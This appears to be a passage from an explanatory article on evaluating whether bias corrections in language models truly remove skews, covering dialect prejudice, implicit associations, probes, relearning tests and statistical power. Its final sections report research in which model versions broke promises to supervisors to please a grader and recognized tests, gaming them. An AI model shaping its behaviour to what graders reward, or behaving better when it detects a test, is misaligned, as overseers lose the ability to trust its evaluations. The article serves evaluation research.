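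Anyone using a model through its programming interface can leave out their own instructions, but only the company can turn off the filters and hidden instructions it applies to every request.

### Changing the context

A correction may cover only the situations its developers had in mind. For example, a few details about the employer brought back racial gaps in hiring decisions. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues found the same problem with a correction for dialect (*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, 2026). They paired each of 2,019 tweets in African American English with a Standard American English version with the same meaning. Three models then rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness.

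The models rated the African American English versions of tweets worse than the Standard English versions on most traits, and the differences grew when both versions appeared side by side. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give both versions the score it had originally given the Standard English one. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the gap shrank for half of the traits. When it compared them, the gap shrank for four traits and grew for eight. An employer who used such a model to rank applicants against one another would be relying on side-by-side comparison, which the correction did not fix.

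This test needs only ordinary access to the model, but an evaluator who tries enough contexts will find a skew by chance. With a 5% false-alarm rate, testing 20 contexts produces one false alarm on average, even if the model is perfectly fair. The evaluator therefore needs to confirm any skew on fresh cases. A new context can also change the correct answer, so the evaluator has to work it out again.

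### Dialect and stated views about race

Preference training, which rewards the answers that people rate highly, can improve what a model says about a group without changing how it treats people who seem to belong to that group. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* by adapting a method from linguistics in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in two dialects.

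Researchers gave 12 models texts in African American English or Standard American English. In one pair, the first text ended "they be feelin too real" and the second "they feel too real". Without mentioning race, the researchers asked what a person who says this tends to be like and compared the probabilities of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

When the researchers asked directly about African Americans, GPT-4's strongest associations included "intelligent" and "brilliant". When they gave it texts in African American English, its strongest associations were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The prejudice also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where a text by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standard English. For defendants who had committed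 murder, they chose death over life in prison 27.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in Standard English.

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no preference training, with GPT-3.5, which did, to see what the training had changed. The table shows how favorable the models' top adjectives were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

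| What the model responded to | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A direct question about African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Text in African American English | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The first row shows a large improvement, while the change in the second was not statistically significant. The −0.22 comes from the preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. The journal article omits the minus sign, but the test statistic it reports fits the negative value.

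Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the training hid the prejudice. But views about a named race and reactions to a dialect may be separate tendencies, and the training may have addressed only the first. The researchers note that common datasets for preference training have no examples that teach equal treatment of the two dialects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which reward models often scored text in African American English lower, so some training may reinforce the prejudice. Under either explanation, a test with questions only about race would miss the problem.

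### Associations and choices

In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap without using dialect. GPT-4 did well on standard bias tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" 98% of the time when questions gave too little information to answer.

Bai and colleagues then gave eight models a word association test. The prompt lists words such as "wedding" and "office", and the model must write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is the share of family words given to Julia plus the share of career words given to Ben, minus 1. A model that gives Julia five of seven family words and Ben six of seven career words scores 5/7 + 6/7 − 1 = 0.57. A score of 0 is balanced, and 1 is completely stereotyped. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant words with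 "black".

In a second test, the models had to make choices. For instance, they wrote short profiles of a Black and a White job candidate, then recommended one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. Each test showed bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes. The models refused about 20% of the choices but none of the word associations, so refusal rules evidently did not cover the association test.

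The preprint *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* reports that each one-point rise in GPT-4's association score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. But GPT-4 paired the words and then made the choice in the same conversation, so the pairings may have influenced the choice. The association test also forces the model to pair every word with a group, so a model could reproduce a well-known stereotype on the test and ignore it when judging a real applicant. Bai and colleagues use the score to decide where to look further. They do not necessarily want it to be zero, because a model with no such associations might be unable to recognize a stereotype.

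### Retests on newer models

Retests published in 2026 mostly cover models from 2025 or earlier, and they still find bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) repeated the association test on 15 stereotypes, with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

| Models | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
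|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The Claude result fits masking because the bias returned when the researchers turned off reasoning in the same model. Reasoning did not weaken every association, since the models still linked "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones, perhaps because no developer had trained them to avoid those associations. The OpenAI comparison is weaker evidence because it uses two different models.

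*Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study in medicine, found biased associations in all ten models tested in mid-2025. Stronger associations again predicted biased choices, but a reasoning model did not do significantly better than a standard one.

The dialect results have held up less clearly. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, asked ten open models to judge tenants, neighbors and roommates from what they said. On average, negative adjectives were about 17% more probable after African American English than after Standard English. As a check, they replaced the dialects with trivial differences, such as liking red or blue. The dialects changed the probabilities only modestly more than these did. With more than 580,000 scores, even a tiny difference is statistically significant, so comparing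 the dialects with trivial differences is more informative than testing for significance.

The study also shows how a probability can mislead. Nigerian Pidgin made "loud" more probable in descriptions of roommates, but it made "quiet" more probable by nearly as much. This looks more like difficulty with unfamiliar text than a stereotype. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), the result depended on the method. All six models assigned higher word probabilities to Standard English continuations of a passage of African American English. But when the models had to choose between two continuations, Gemma-3 picked the African American English one 63% of the time.

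Naming the dialect can increase a model's bias, as it did for two of the three models in Kondapally and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons. Evaluators therefore have to test with group membership both stated and unstated, without assuming which will show less bias.

### Looking inside the model

Some corrections make a tendency disappear from one internal measure but leave it elsewhere in the model. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) studied word embeddings, an older technology that represents each word as a list of numbers. Earlier researchers had defined a word's gender bias as its position along the direction from "she" to "he". One correction set that position to zero for words such as "nurse". Another trained new embeddings that kept gender information in a single number, which users could drop.

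Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias, half male-biased and half female-biased. They trained a classifier on the corrected embeddings of 1,000 of these words, then used it to predict the original bias of the other 4,000. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correction | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the gender direction | 98.3% | 88.9% |
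| Training with gender kept separate | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The corrections had changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but left most relations between other words unchanged. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". A résumé screener built on these embeddings could learn to favor words associated with men without using the gender direction.

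A probe is a classifier trained to predict a property, such as gender, from a model's internal representations. It can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. An embedding that groups words by topic will also contain some gender associations, because topics and stereotypes overlap. Likewise, a hiring model may represent an applicant's gender to choose the right pronoun without using it to decide whom to interview.

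A causal edit gives stronger evidence than a probe. The evaluator swaps the internal signal for gender, as Nguyen and Tan did for race, and checks whether the decision changes. Suppose a probe identifies gender 95% of the time, but swapping the signal changes only one decision in 500. The model still encodes gender, but its decisions on this task hardly depend on it. If the swap changes 50 decisions in 500, gender still affects the outcome after the correction.

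The results of edits can also be misleading. A large edit may simply damage the model, as when Nguyen and Tan's correction made Gemma reject nearly everyone, so the evaluator should compare its effect with that of a random edit of the same size. An edit with no effect may have missed the place where the model encodes the attribute.

### Retraining the model

Researchers who study unlearning try to make a trained model lose particular knowledge. They often finish with a relearning test, in which they train the model a little more and see how fast the knowledge returns. If a tendency comes back after training on unrelated text, that is good evidence that it was hidden rather than removed, since the text could not have taught it. Circuit breaking failed a test of this kind when training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid its effect.

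Training on related examples can teach a model a tendency it never had, but it brings back a hidden one faster. The evaluator therefore needs to compare the corrected model with one that never had the tendency. If the corrected model reaches a 10-point gap after 50 biased examples and the comparison model needs 1,000, the correction left most of the tendency in place. If both need about 1,000, the correction more likely removed it.

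A good comparison model is hard to find for common social biases, because nearly every language model has learned from similar web text. The test's outcome also depends on the amount and type of further training. A tendency that is still absent after 100 training steps may return after 10,000, so evaluators should report how much further training they used and what kind.

### Cases where the skewed answer is right

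Both masking and removal can overcorrect. A test set should therefore include cases where the answer that looks skewed is correct, such as a request to depict German soldiers in 1943 or a user who is right and expects agreement.

Suppose a chatbot agrees with 40% of users who are wrong and 95% of users who are right. After a correction for flattery, it agrees with 10% and 70%. A test with only mistaken users would show a large improvement. But if 80% of users are right, the chatbot's overall error rate has risen from 12% to 26%, because it now disputes many more correct statements.

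Hiring tests need résumés with different qualifications as well as identical ones, to catch a model that looks fair only because it can't judge candidates.

### How many cases a test needs

Small gaps require large samples. With separate cases in each group, the number needed per group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' true rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. An evaluator needs about 9,800 cases per group to distinguish 50% from 52%, but only about 270 per group for a 12-point gap, such as 44% against 56%.

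A test can miss a real gap if it has too few cases. If 270 cases per group produce identical rates, the 95% confidence interval for the difference still runs from about −8 to 8 percentage points. With 9,800 per group, it narrows to about ±1.4 points. Before calling a tendency removed, an evaluator should decide in advance of testing how large a gap would matter, then collect enough cases to rule out a gap that large.

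The evaluator can reduce the work by giving the model each résumé twice, under two names. Only the decisions that change then count toward measuring the gap. If 4% of decisions change in one group's favor and 2% in the other's, the gap is again two points, but about 1,200 pairs will detect it. Running the same résumé 50 times does not replace running 50 different résumés, because the result may depend on something peculiar to that one.

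### Models that recognize tests or aim to please graders

Even a large and varied test can mislead if the model's good behavior depends on what it expects a grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study from OpenAI and the AI safety evaluator Apollo Research. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

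They made two copies of each version and fine-tuned them on invented documents. One copy learned that its grader rewarded finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward completion | Grader said to reward honesty |
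|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version's honesty depended much more on the grader than the earlier version's did, but an evaluator who saw only the 9% would think the later version was more honest. Neither version is the o3 that OpenAI released. The documents may have made honesty more prominent in general, but that would not explain why the gap between the two copies grew from 16 points to 78.

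Højmark and colleagues taught the preferences through documents because a model may recognize a preference stated in the request as a test. In one transcript they selected, GPT-5.5 recognized the stated preference as a test and submitted the code that the request said users preferred. They also warn that training against each failure may teach a model only what graders reward in that setting.

Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by drawing cases from real use. They can also check the model's reasoning for mentions of testing, although a model may change its behavior because it recognizes a test without saying so. Some tests need to be kept out of training, since training on near copies of a test makes its score uninformative. Repeatedly using a test to choose between models also makes its score somewhat less informative. If a developer builds 20 versions and releases the one with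 the best score, part of that score is luck. A reserved test should differ in format and subject from the tests used in development, and its questions should stay private so they don't end up in the next model's training data.

### An order for running the tests

An evaluator can start with the cheap tests and stop early if one of them brings the skew back:

1. Choose the baseline, the smallest gap that matters and the number of cases. Set aside a reserved test that nobody will use during development.
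2. Measure the system as users get it. Count refusals, and include cases where the skewed answer is right.
3. Turn off the system prompt and filters one at a time. If the skew returns, the constraint was masking it, and the remaining question is whether the constraint will be in place wherever people use the model.
4. Try new formats, realistic details, long conversations and side-by-side comparisons. Add indirect measures, with a trivial difference as a control.
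5. If the model's internals are available, use a probe to find where it encodes the attribute, then a causal edit to see whether decisions depend on it.
6. Retrain copies of the model on unrelated and then related data, alongside a comparison model. Use another pair of copies to vary what the model has learned about its grader.
7. Run the reserved test once, on the final version. If the developer changes the model in response, the next version needs a new reserved test.
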